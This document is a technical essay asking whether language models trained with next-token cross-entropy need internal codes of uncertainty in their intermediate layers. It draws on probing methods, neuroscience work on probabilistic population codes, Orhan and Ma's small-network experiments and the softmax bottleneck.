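# Does next-token training with cross-entropy remove the need for internal codes of uncertainty?

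## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Suppose the text is "The two sides signed the agreement in" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70%. The other 30% is spread over Brussels, Geneva, some months and years, and tens of thousands of less likely tokens. The network produces these percentages only in the last step of its computation. The question is where in the network the 70% exists before then.

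Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about brains, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The question reached artificial networks partly through Orhan and Ma (2017), who reported in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* that small networks trained only on correct answers still kept information about uncertainty in their hidden layers. Language models also learn only from correct answers, but they already output a probability for every possible next token, so it is unclear whether they need information about uncertainty in their hidden layers too.

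### How a network arrives at 70%

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back in. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. An intermediate layer is any layer before the last version of that vector. From the last version, one matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

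p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If Paris and Brussels were the only candidates, 70% against 30% would correspond to a logit difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The question is therefore easy to answer at the end of the network, where the 70% is represented as a difference between two logits, computed from the final vector by a single matrix. It is harder to answer at layer 10 of 40, because nothing in the architecture marks any part of the vector there as a probability.

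Training supplies no probabilities either. The model processes existing text, produces a distribution at each position, and receives the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gave "Paris" 70% and "Brussels" 30%, the loss is 0.36 when the text continues with "Paris" and 1.20 when it continues with "Brussels". Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss over an enormous number of positions. A target that gives only the right answer, without a probability, is non-probabilistic feedback.

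It can still teach correct probabilities. Suppose that in contexts like this one "Paris" follows 70% of the time and "Brussels" 30%. A model that states probability q for Paris then pays, on average,

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which comes to 0.76 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.61 at q = 0.7, where it is lowest. A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities is a proper scoring rule, or proper loss. Squared error is another example. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, attach a warning: the guarantee concerns the best of all possible predictors, while real training searches a restricted family of networks and stops at an approximate minimum.

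Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model assigns claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them turn out true. Calibration differs from accuracy, as Błasiok and colleagues point out, since a forecaster who always states the average rate is perfectly calibrated but may be of little use. The clearest case for language models is the base model, which is the model after next-token pretraining and before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Those later stages add goals other than predicting ordinary text, so a change in calibration after them is weak evidence of what pretraining produced.

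### What would count as a code for uncertainty

Researchers usually look inside a model with a linear probe. They record the activations at some layer, fit a linear function that predicts a quantity from them, such as how spread out the final distribution is, and check the fit on new text. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard inference that if the probe does well, the model has learned information relevant to that quantity. It also notes that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model.

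A probe finds decodable information, which an outside reader can extract whether or not the network uses it. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, observe that the retina already contains probabilistic information, because anyone can apply Bayes' rule to its activity, but that this should not count as the brain representing a probability. Similarly, the token vectors at the bottom of a language model contain the whole prompt, so a clever enough reader could work out from them whatever distribution the prompt supports. Requiring a linear reader makes the test harder to pass, but it still tests only what the reader can extract.

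Decoding can also make neurons appear to encode uncertainty when they don't. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, a study of recordings from the hippocampus, points out that noisy activity never determines an animal's position exactly, so decoding it always gives a distribution over positions, even if the neurons encoded only one.

From here on, an uncertainty code means a pattern of activity that varies with how uncertain the network should be and that later computation uses as information about that uncertainty. This involves three separate claims: that uncertainty can be decoded from a layer, that the layer has a definite format for it, and that later layers rely on that format. The third is the most demanding, and a successful probe supports only the first. The definition that Haefner and colleagues propose for brains covers the other two. It requires a mapping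 from activity to probability distributions, and later computation that is consistent with both that mapping and the rules of probability. In the philosophical literature on language models, Harding's criteria for representation, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), similarly require that the system use the information to perform its task.

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) offers the most usable checklist, which has four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Its running example is an observer judging the orientation of a striped pattern.

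Activity is sensitive to uncertainty if it changes when uncertainty changes. A neuron that only tracked contrast would meet this criterion, because fainter patterns are harder to judge. Specificity requires that the activity still follow uncertainty when contrast stays fixed. In a language model, the feature to hold fixed could instead be word rarity, prompt length or position in the sentence. Invariance requires that the activity stay the same when an unrelated feature changes but uncertainty doesn't. For example, an even choice between two cities might produce much the same activity in a news report and in a novel. Functionality requires that the activity cause behaviour, such as a decision that weighs sources of information by how uncertain each one is. Walker and colleagues treat all of these as matters of degree. They also concede that claims about representation are ultimately causal,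 while most studies of brains rest on correlations. Researchers who study language models have an advantage here because they can overwrite an activation and run the network again.

*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) addresses two difficulties that the checklist leaves unresolved. Suppose someone hesitates to cross a road at night because a car is approaching. Their brain might represent uncertainty about the car's speed, or it might represent only darkness and have learned to be cautious in the dark. Lippl and colleagues would vary the source of the uncertainty. If different mixtures of rain and darkness that leave the person equally uncertain produce the same brain activity, uncertainty is the simpler description of what that activity represents. A language-model version would fit a probe on cases where uncertainty comes from ambiguous wording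 and test it on cases where uncertainty comes from an obscure fact.

The other difficulty is that almost any computation looks like probabilistic inference under suitably chosen assumptions. Minimising almost any loss is equivalent to maximising a probability under some matching model, and Lippl and colleagues list cross-entropy among the losses for which this holds. The loss alone therefore cannot show that the steps inside a network handle probabilities. Lippl and colleagues propose testing transfer instead. The subject first learns a new use for a quantity in cases without uncertainty, and the experimenter then introduces uncertainty. If the new task calls for the square of a quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the correct expected answer is μ² + σ². A subject who adds the σ² without practice on uncertain cases is plausibly computing with a distribution.

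Neuroscientists have two main proposals for the format of such a code. In a probabilistic population code, the joint activity of many neurons represents a whole distribution rather than a single estimate. In the standard version, log probabilities are linear in the activity (a softmax layer has a related form), so independent evidence can be combined by adding activity, and a stronger response means a narrower distribution. In a sampling code, activity at each moment is one draw from the distribution, and greater uncertainty makes the draws vary more. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* describes an observable difference between the two, which is that variability can change independently of the average response in a sampling code but not in a population code. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, ordinarily computes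 the same activations whenever it receives the same text. Those activations don't vary from moment to moment as samples would, so the population code is the closer analogue.

### Uncertainty about what?

The 70% probability on "Paris" is uncertainty about the next token. People can easily confuse it with other kinds of uncertainty, which causes problems.

Any text comes from a source with a state the reader cannot see, such as an author's plan, the topic or the rule that generates a sequence. A reader's belief state is the probability distribution over those hidden states, given the tokens so far. Uncertainty about the hidden state can be low when uncertainty about the next token is high, and vice versa. Someone who reads a record of flips from a coin known to be fair has nothing left to learn about the source but still cannot predict the next flip. Halfway through a detective story, a reader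 may have no idea who the culprit is but be almost certain that the token after "Scotland" is "Yard". In psychology, *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* makes a similar distinction between doubt about the outcome of a gamble and doubt about the probability itself.

The probability that a model's answer is correct also differs from its next-token probabilities. Asked for the capital of France, a model may put 70% on "Paris" and most of the rest on "The", as the opening of "The capital is Paris", so the next token is uncertain even though the answer is not. Conversely, a model may put 99% on a popular misconception. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) builds a tree of every sequence the model could produce and includes a judge who interprets the results, so that probabilities attach to outcomes instead of wordings. Those probabilities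 still describe what the model would answer, not whether the answer is right. Work such as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tries to estimate correctness from the hidden states instead of the output probabilities.

The softmax output directly represents only the next-token distribution. An argument that this distribution makes uncertainty codes in earlier layers unnecessary may therefore fail for belief states, and a probe that predicts wrong answers may be detecting something other than next-token uncertainty. Brain research does not settle the matter. *Different types of uncertainty distinguished by monkey prefrontal neurons* reports that neuroscientists still disagree about whether different kinds of uncertainty share one neural representation.

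### Two answers

Two lines of argument lead to opposite expectations about the intermediate layers. Neither has an organised camp behind it, and *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021), a review about brains with some remarks on deep networks, contains material for both.

One answer is that the softmax already represents the uncertainty. Earlier layers could pass on definite, point-like features: this is a news report, the sentence needs a place, the subject is a climate agreement. The last matrix, which training has fitted to how often each city follows that combination, would then produce the 70%. The probability would be stored in the weights, and no activation before the final vector would have to vary with uncertainty. Koblinger and colleagues give the general form of the argument. The best action is a function of the observations, and a network can implement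 that function without computing a distribution along the way. They describe image classifiers in similar terms: under cross-entropy, the last hidden layer comes to encode the posterior, the distribution over classes given the image, and only that layer does so.

The opposing answer is that a model cannot compute the right probabilities unless graded evidence travels forward through its layers. Suppose Paris and Brussels were equally likely beforehand, and three passages in the prompt bear independently on which city is correct. Two passages favour Brussels by 3 to 1 each, and one favours Paris by 21 to 1. The combined odds are 21 to 9 for Paris, or 70%. In logarithms this is ln 21 − 2 ln 3, about 0.85, the same logit gap as before. A layer that kept only the best guess from each passage would pass on two guesses of Brussels and one of Paris, and nobody could recover 70% from those guesses.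 Koblinger and colleagues make a related argument about combining observations, and they conjecture that image classifiers are sometimes badly calibrated because their intermediate layers lack uncertainty.

One possible reply is that an earlier layer could pass on a plain label identifying which passage the text contains, and leave the last matrix to supply the 21 and the 3s and add their logarithms. This works when each passage is unambiguous, but less well if the meaning of the 21-to-1 passage depends on a pronoun that may refer to either delegation, because a definite label discards that uncertainty, which should affect the final sum.

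The strength of the second answer's claim also matters. Koblinger and colleagues argue mainly that representing uncertainty lets a system learn from less data and with less memory. They grant that a non-probabilistic system can learn any decision task after long enough training. Language models are trained for a very long time, but they also meet a vast variety of contexts. A network also need not represent uncertainty in every layer or about every variable. Koblinger and colleagues describe hybrid systems that keep distributions over some intermediate variables and single best estimates of others. For example, a network might hold a graded estimate of which agreement the text means, but only a yes or no on whether the sentence is in the past tense.

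## Small networks trained on labels without probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the correct uncertainty in a simple perceptual task, but nobody can calculate it for an ordinary sentence. Orhan and Ma therefore took their tasks from laboratory experiments on perception. This let them compare each network's output with the best possible answer to the same noisy input and examine what the hidden layer contained.

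### The tasks and the feedback

The networks receive input from groups of simulated neurons, with 50 to a group in most tasks. Each neuron fires most for a preferred stimulus, such as a particular position. Its spike count on each trial is drawn from a Poisson distribution. A multiplier called the gain scales the expected counts of a whole group and changes from trial to trial. Higher gain means more spikes and a more reliable signal. If all positions are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is roughly the average of the neurons' preferred positions, weighted by their spike counts. The variance of the posterior, which is the distribution over positions given the spikes, is inversely proportional to the number of spikes.

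Suppose one group of neurons responds to the sound of a bird with 20 spikes that average to position 10, and another responds to the sight of it with 60 spikes that average to position 14. The best estimate of the bird's position is (20 × 10 + 60 × 14) / 80 = 13. A network that weighted the two cues equally would output 12. To output 13, a network has to give sight three times the weight of sound, and the spikes are its only source of information about which cue is more reliable.

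Most of the networks have a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, with 200 units in the main simulations. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. In categorical tasks, this sum also passes through a sigmoid, the two-option version of softmax.

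In three tasks, the network has to output a number. The first is cue combination, the task in the bird example. The second is coordinate transformation, in which the network adds an object's position relative to the eye to the eye's position in the head. The third is Kalman filtering, in which the network tracks a drifting value over 25 time steps. For this task, Orhan and Ma used a recurrent network, whose hidden layer also receives its own activity from the previous step.

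Four tasks require a categorical answer. In binary categorisation, the network decides whether a noisy orientation came from a narrow or a broad category with the same average. In causal inference, it decides whether two measurements had one source or two. In stimulus demixing, it identifies which of four odours are present in a mixture, and in visual search, it decides whether a target is present among four items. Two more tasks test the hidden layer, for a total of nine.

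After each trial, Orhan and Ma gave the networks only the true value or the correct label, never a variance or a probability. They used squared error as the loss for numbers and cross-entropy for categories.

### How close the networks came to the optimum

For numerical tasks, Orhan and Ma measured the percentage by which the network's root mean squared error exceeded that of the posterior mean, which is the best possible estimate under squared error. For categorical tasks, they measured information loss, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's output, divided by the information that the input carries about the category. The divergence equals the extra cross-entropy loss a network incurs by not outputting the true posterior. A network that reproduces the posterior exactly scores 0%, and one that outputs only the base rates scores 100%.

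The trained networks were near-optimal on both measures. With enough hidden units, they reached the 10% threshold in every task except visual search, for which Orhan and Ma set the threshold at 15%. The number of hidden units required grew more slowly than the number of inputs. Growth was fastest in coordinate transformation, where ten times as many inputs required about 3.6 times as many hidden units. Reference models that ignored differences in reliability did much worse, except in coordinate transformation, where the best answer doesn't depend on those differences.

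To test whether the networks had simply memorised a suitable response for each combination of gains, Orhan and Ma trained a cue-combination network on just 50 examples in which both gains were low or both were high. Weighting the cues equally would have worked almost as well on those examples. They then tested the network with unequal gains and conflicting cues. It shifted weight towards the more reliable cue across a 25-fold range of gain ratios, with an error 10.9% above the optimum. This is a limited form of the transfer test that Lippl and colleagues recommend. Orhan and Ma attribute the success partly to the task, whose solution stays the same when both gains change together, and partly to how such networks behave outside their training data.

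### Freezing the hidden layer

A network can estimate position well without retaining how uncertain the estimate is. If both gains in the bird example fall by half, the groups fire 10 and 30 spikes and the best estimate is still 13, although its variance has doubled. An output of 13 minimizes the expected squared error in both cases, so the hidden layer could discard the difference in variance without increasing that error.

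Orhan and Ma tested whether a network's hidden layer encodes how reliable its estimate is. They trained a network on two cues, froze its hidden layer, and connected that layer to a larger network with a third cue. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three. Suppose the first two cues give a best estimate of 13, and the third cue has 20 spikes at position 18. The third cue should move the estimate to 14 if the first two had 80 spikes in total, but to about 14.7 if they had 40. The larger network receives the first two cues only through the frozen layer, so it cannot weight the third cue correctly unless that layer distinguishes a reliable estimate of 13 from an unreliable one.

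The larger networks performed this task almost optimally. They also did so when the frozen layer came from coordinate transformation, a task whose best answer does not depend on reliability. Orhan and Ma got the same result after training the original networks with absolute error instead of squared error.

The test therefore shows that the hidden layer retains uncertainty in a form that later computation can learn to use, but not that the original network used it. In the two-cue network, the only later computation is a weighted sum that produces 13 however wide the posterior is. In the terms used here, the width is decodable information in that network, and it is part of an uncertainty code only in the larger network, where another stage depends on it.

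Kalman filtering is different because the original task requires the width. At each step the network has to weigh a new measurement against its previous estimate, and the correct weight depends on that estimate's uncertainty. With the drift that Orhan and Ma used, a new measurement of variance 2 should get 48% of the weight if the previous estimate's variance was 1 and 68% if it was 4. Only the recurrent layer can keep that variance between steps. Near-optimal tracking is therefore evidence that the network used information about uncertainty, although Orhan and Ma did not alter the layer's activity to confirm which feature of it mattered.

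### Sparsity and mean activity

The hidden layers represented reliability in two ways, depending on the task. In cue combination, the correct output stays the same when both gains double. Orhan and Ma call such tasks gain-invariant. These tasks are difficult for a network with a linear readout because doubling the input spikes would ordinarily increase the output, so the hidden layer has to keep its average response steady as its input grows.

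Orhan and Ma explain how it does this with a simplified model of a typical hidden unit. At gain g, the unit's total input across trials and units is approximately normal, with

mean = gμ + μ_b and variance = g²σ² + σ_b²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted input at a gain of one, and μ_b and σ_b are those of the biases. Training on gain-invariant tasks made the input weights mostly negative and the biases mostly positive. At low gain, the positive biases keep many units active. As gain rises, the negative weights push the average input down, so more units fall below zero and become silent. The spread of inputs also widens, so the units that remain active respond more strongly.

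These two effects can almost cancel. With illustrative values of μ = −0.6, μ_b = 1.2 and both standard deviations equal to 1, doubling the gain from 1 to 2 reduces the share of active units from 66% to 50% but raises their average response from 1.38 to 1.78, so the mean over all units barely changes, from 0.91 to 0.89. The layer has become sparser, so sparsity now indicates reliability.

The trained coordinate-transformation network behaved as the model predicts. Orhan and Ma measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few units respond strongly and most barely respond. Across trials, sparsity correlated with the mean input response, which follows the gain (r = 0.81). The mean hidden response did not correlate significantly with the mean input response (r = 0.09).

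In causal inference, the correct output changes with gain. A disagreement between two measurements is stronger evidence for separate sources when the measurements are precise. The log-odds grow roughly in proportion to the gain, so doubling the gain can raise confidence from 70% to about 84%. Orhan and Ma call such tasks gain-dependent. In networks trained on this task, the average weights and biases ended up near zero. As gain increases, the share of active units stays about the same but their responses grow, so the layer's mean activity indicates reliability.

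How the networks encoded reliability depended on the readout as well as the task. For the numerical tasks, Orhan and Ma also trained networks that divide the weighted sum of hidden activity by the total hidden activity. This divisive normalisation cancels a common change in scale, so mean hidden activity no longer has to stay steady. In these networks, reliability appeared in mean activity instead of sparsity, although the tasks and the loss were the same.

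Both codes leave open the specificity question that Walker and colleagues raise. In these simulations, high gain makes the input both more reliable and stronger, so a hidden layer that responded only to input strength would show the same correlations. Orhan and Ma trained one set of cue-combination networks on input whose reliability changed while its average strength stayed constant. Those networks were also near-optimal, so total input strength can't have been their only guide to reliability. But Orhan and Ma analyzed sparsity and mean activity only in the experiments where gain multiplied the whole response, so their analysis doesn't show which code the constant-strength networks used.

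### The loss was already cross-entropy

The phrase "non-probabilistic feedback" in the title of Orhan and Ma's paper distinguishes it from earlier work, in which researchers had designed networks partly by hand or trained them on explicitly probabilistic objectives. Four of the paper's seven main tasks used cross-entropy on class labels, so the phrase does not mark a contrast with language models, which learn probabilities through the same loss.

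The next token in a text is the same kind of label. Ordinary pretraining therefore gives a language model non-probabilistic feedback too, since "non-probabilistic" describes the target, not the loss. Feedback would be probabilistic if the target were a distribution, as when one model learns to reproduce all the probabilities that another assigns.

So the small categorical networks are closer to language models than the paper's title suggests. Their outputs also approximated the posterior probabilities of the classes, as theory predicts for cross-entropy with enough data and capacity. Yet reliability still showed up in their hidden activity, and in different forms:

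| Task | Training loss | Hidden activity that mainly followed reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Squared error | Sparsity |
| Coordinate transformation | Squared error | Sparsity |
| Kalman filtering | Squared error | Sparsity |
| Binary categorisation | Cross-entropy | Sparsity |
| Causal inference | Cross-entropy | Mean activity |
| Visual search | Cross-entropy | Mean activity |
| Stimulus demixing | Cross-entropy | Mean activity |

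Binary categorisation and causal inference had the same loss and the same kind of output but developed different codes, because their optimal rules depend on gain in different ways. In binary categorisation, the log-odds level off as gain rises, since the two categories overlap and even a perfect reading of the orientation leaves some doubt about the category. The task therefore becomes approximately gain-invariant. In causal inference, the log-odds keep growing. Binary categorisation also shares its code with three tasks trained on squared error. The loss alone therefore did not determine the code, and the table gives no particular reason to look for sparsity in a language model.

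The comparison with language models is limited because a feedforward network with one hidden layer computes its output directly from that layer, which therefore corresponds to a language model's final vector. Even someone who thinks only the last step represents uncertainty would expect to find it there. The categorical networks show that a probabilistic output and hidden information about reliability can coexist under cross-entropy, but not that a deep network needs such information at an intermediate layer, such as layer 10 of 40. The frozen-layer test addresses this more directly because it places further computation after the hidden layer, but Orhan and Ma applied it only to layers trained on cue combination and coordinate transformation, neither of which used cross-entropy.

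### How much would survive without training?

Orhan and Ma expect that the variance and other higher moments of the posterior can generally be decoded from nonlinear functions of hidden activity, even when the task does not require them. They compare this with random projections, where a small number of random weighted sums can preserve most of the information in a signal. On this view, the hidden layer retains information about uncertainty simply because the input contains it and nothing in the network removes it.

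The sizes of the networks make this plausible. A cue-combination network has 100 input neurons and 200 hidden units, so it does not need to compress its input. The width of the posterior is also easy to obtain from the input, because it depends on the total number of spikes. This resembles the retina example from Haefner and colleagues. Orhan and Ma do not describe the obvious control, which would be to run the frozen-layer test on a hidden layer with random weights. If the larger network did equally well with that layer, training on the first task would have contributed little.

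Orhan and Ma also trained networks in which the hidden layer stayed random and only the readout learned. These performed far worse than fully trained networks of the same size, and in cue combination their error was more than twice the optimum. One reason, from a theoretical result they cite, is that approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n trainable hidden units, but in proportion to 1/n^(2/d) with n fixed units, where d is the dimensionality of the problem. For d = 10, halving the error takes twice as many trainable units but 32 times as many fixed ones. Random layers may thus preserve information about uncertainty, but training clearly helps put it in a form that a simple readout can use well.

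Later work on recurrent networks suggests something similar. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* cites a study of value prediction in which a linear readout could recover beliefs even from untrained networks. In the paper's own task, which required a discrete choice between acting and waiting, the network approached Bayes-optimal performance only when training also adjusted the recurrent connections. A successful readout is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to represent uncertainty, unless the same readout does worse on an untrained network.

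### Later networks and rival codes

In *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities*, Quax, Bosch and colleagues (2021) nearly replicated the categorical experiments. They trained a network with 50 Poisson input neurons, 200 rectified linear units and a softmax over two classes, using cross-entropy on labels. They also varied how often each class occurred, from 25% to 75% of trials. The network's output probabilities matched the Bayesian posterior, including the effect of these base rates.

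The sparsity result held for input quality, since fewer hidden units responded when contrast was higher. But more units responded to a class when it was more common. Better input and a stronger prior expectation both make the network more certain of a typical example, yet they changed sparsity in opposite directions. Mean activity rose with both in this task, but in a second task, where the network estimated a number, it generally rose with contrast and fell when the prior became narrower. Neither measure therefore worked as a general scale of certainty. By the invariance criterion of Walker and colleagues, sparsity in these networks is better described as a sign of input quality.

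Quax and colleagues also found that the network stored the base rates in the biases of its hidden units. Units that favoured the more common class had higher biases, so they became active more easily, while the average input and output weights did not change. The network therefore stored a fixed expectation in its parameters, much as a language model would store the 70% on "Paris" under the softmax-only answer.

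Quax and colleagues then added a cue that indicated, on each trial, which class was more likely. Fixed biases could no longer supply the right expectation, so the cue had to change how the hidden units responded. It could act through two routes, one that shifted each unit's bias and one that scaled its response. When they switched off the bias route in the trained network, the cue's effect on accuracy almost disappeared, whereas switching off the scaling route reduced it only slightly. This is direct causal evidence that later computation depended on the shift in hidden activity. However, the cue was an unambiguous label, and the trained parameters supplied the probability that went with it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the context is uncertain.

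*Dynamical Mechanism of Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference Under Probabilistic Population Codes* (Ichikawa and Kataoka, 2021) reports a different code in a recurrent network. Ichikawa and Kataoka trained feedforward and recurrent networks to produce outputs that varied over 80 time steps like draws from the posterior. In the feedforward network, a larger share of hidden units became active as the posterior widened, which agrees with the sparsity code. In the recurrent network, activity under steady input settled at a fixed point that differed for each combination of posterior mean and standard deviation. Noise in the input made the activity fluctuate around that point. For narrow posteriors, the network controlled the spread of the output through the direction of the fluctuations, since only fluctuations along the readout direction affect the output. For wide posteriors, the fixed points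 became less stable and the fluctuations grew.

Unlike Orhan and Ma, Ichikawa and Kataoka used probabilistic feedback, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and the true posterior as the loss. Because this loss trained the network to sample, the sampling isn't evidence that labels alone would produce it. They also trained a recurrent network to output just the posterior mean, and its fixed points still varied with the standard deviation. This supports the finding that hidden activity can retain information about uncertainty that isn't needed for the output. However, the direction in which a change in uncertainty moved the activity depended on the mean in this network, whereas it was much the same for all means in the sampling network. A single linear probe would therefore have more difficulty reading uncertainty from the network trained on the mean alone, even if all the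 information were there.

Sampling can also arise without a loss that compares the output with a posterior. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* describes a recurrent spiking network whose neurons learn to reduce the mismatch between activity evoked by stimuli and activity the network generates itself. Groups of neurons come to represent particular stimuli, and without input the network reactivates these groups about as often as their stimuli occurred. The connections within each group store these frequencies.

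## What cross-entropy requires of the last layer and of earlier layers

Orhan and Ma's results on small networks don't show what a deep network needs in its intermediate layers. The training loss determines the best possible output exactly, but it constrains earlier layers only through their effect on the output.

### The best possible output

Suppose that in some context the next token is y with true probability p(y), and the model gives it probability q(y). The model's average loss in that context is

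−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over tokens with weights p(y) shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is zero. So the loss is lowest only when q(y) = p(y) for every token.

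In the earlier example, where "Paris" follows 70% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.61 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), all of it entropy. Assigning "Paris" a probability of 90% instead of 70% adds 0.15 nats of divergence, and assigning it 50% adds 0.08.

At the optimum, each logit equals the token's true log-probability plus a constant shared by every token in that context. The constant can differ between contexts because softmax cancels it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that no other logits give the true distribution. The log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Brussels" are −0.36 and −1.20, so logits of 5.00 and 4.15 would also be correct.

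The "true distribution" is an idealisation. Almost every long passage occurs only once, so nobody can count what usually follows it. The derivation needs an assumption like that of Yang and colleagues, who treat a language as a set of contexts, each paired with a distribution over next tokens.

### The final vector as a population code

Let h be the final vector and u_y the row of the last matrix that belongs to token y. The logit of y is their dot product, u_y · h, and the model's distribution is

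q(y|x) = exp(u_y · h) / Σ_y′ exp(u_y′ · h)

The formula for a linear probabilistic population code, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006 and Beck and colleagues developed, is very similar. If r is a list of spike counts and s is a possible stimulus, then

p(s|r) ∝ f(s) exp(k(s) · r)

Here k(s) is a list of weights, one per neuron, and f(s) is a factor that doesn't depend on the spikes, such as a prior probability. The spike counts correspond to h, and k(s) corresponds to u_y. A language model can supply the equivalent of f(s) by keeping one entry of h constant.

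For example, suppose one neuron fires 6 spikes on average when an object moves left and 2 when it moves right, and a second neuron does the reverse. If the counts follow independent Poisson distributions, each spike from the first neuron multiplies the odds of leftward motion by 3, and each spike from the second divides them by 3. Counts of 5 and 4 give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If the object becomes easier to see and every average doubles, counts of 10 and 8 give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The readout's weights on the two counts are ln 3 and −ln 3 in both cases, so it needs no separate signal about visibility.

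The weights are logarithms because these distributions belong to the exponential family, in which the probability of the data is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of functions of the data. For independent Poisson neurons, the weights are the logarithms of the average counts (Sokoloski, Aschner and Coen-Cagli, 2021, *Modelling the neural code in large populations of correlated neurons*).

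The noise can also be Gaussian with the same covariance for every stimulus, a case for which *Unraveling Functional Diversity of Cortical Synaptic Architecture* derives the decoder. The term quadratic in the activity is then the same for every stimulus, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves exactly a softmax of linear functions. *Inference by Reparameterization in Neural Population Codes* (2016) explains that two weighted sums are enough for a continuous quantity with a Gaussian posterior. One sum gives the inverse of the variance, and the other gives the mean divided by the variance. If these are 4 and 52, the mean is 13 and the variance is 0.25.

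Conversely, *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (2018) shows that any softmax classifier implicitly assumes an exponential-family model of its inputs. In a language model, the probability of a context given that the next token is "Paris", divided by its probability given that the next token is "Brussels", is therefore proportional to exp((u_Paris − u_Brussels) · h). This follows from applying Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities, so it holds even if the model is badly trained.

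The final vector is therefore formally a code of the same family. It also counts as an uncertainty code in the sense used here, because the softmax uses it as one. But the match follows from the choice of softmax, so it is not evidence of what training produces in earlier layers. Haefner and colleagues warn that papers on neural coding sometimes leave differing assumptions unstated. They also note that recent work has found close relationships between schemes that researchers once considered mutually exclusive.

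The assumption about noise does differ here. *Implementing a Bayes Filter in a Neural Circuit* (2015) defines a probabilistic population code as one that encodes a stimulus by drawing a random response to it. The posterior then describes the uncertainty left by that noise. In *The Redemption of Noise*, Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) stress that this variability is essential to the code in the theory of Ma and colleagues. In a transformer, the text determines h completely. The nearest thing to noise is the variety of texts, since many different passages can precede "Paris" and each produces its own h.

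The noise in a population of neurons determines which readout is correct. In a language model, training adjusts h and the last matrix together, and nothing outside the network fixes the meaning of either. For example, doubling every h and halving every u_y would leave all the probabilities unchanged. So more activity needn't mean more certainty in a language model, as it does in the two-neuron example. Many transformers also rescale the vector to a standard length just before the last matrix, so the vector's direction has to carry the information about certainty.

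### A vector with fewer entries than there are tokens

The final vector, h, has perhaps several thousand entries, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues showed that this mismatch can limit which distributions the model can produce, and they call the limit the softmax bottleneck. The true log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. If h has d entries, every row of the model's logits is a weighted sum of the same d patterns, so the table of logits has rank at most d. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which changes the rank by at most one. If d is smaller than the rank of the true table minus one, the model must therefore get the distribution wrong for at least one context, however powerful the earlier layers are.

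"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" hypothesises that the true table has a high rank but says this is difficult to prove, because nobody has access to the true distribution. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history. The paper also tests a model that averages several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark, this model lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, reducing the loss by about 0.05 nats per word.

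Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the limit is weaker than it looks. They prove that a final vector with just two entries can give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. If the vectors u_y lie at different points on a circle and h points towards the one for "Paris", then "Paris" has the highest logit. Lengthening h raises the probability of "Paris" continuously from an equal share towards 100%, so at some length it is exactly 70%. The bottleneck can still distort how the remaining 30% is spread over the other tokens.

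Godey and Artzi think the more serious problem arises in training. For each token in the vocabulary, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is the model's probability for that token, minus one if the token occurred. These gradients, perhaps 100,000 of them, have to pass back through the last matrix to reach earlier layers, and the matrix compresses them to the width of h. This step removed 95–99% of the gradient's norm in the five model families Godey and Artzi measured, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

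They tested the consequences with an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can in principle predict it almost perfectly after the first token. But as they increased the vocabulary from 1,024 symbols to 131,072 and kept the vector at 576 entries, learning became harder, until none of the learning rates they tried worked. In another experiment, they trained models of about 2 billion parameters with the same layers but narrowed the last matrix by different amounts. The widest version reached the narrowest version's final loss with about one-sixteenth as much text.

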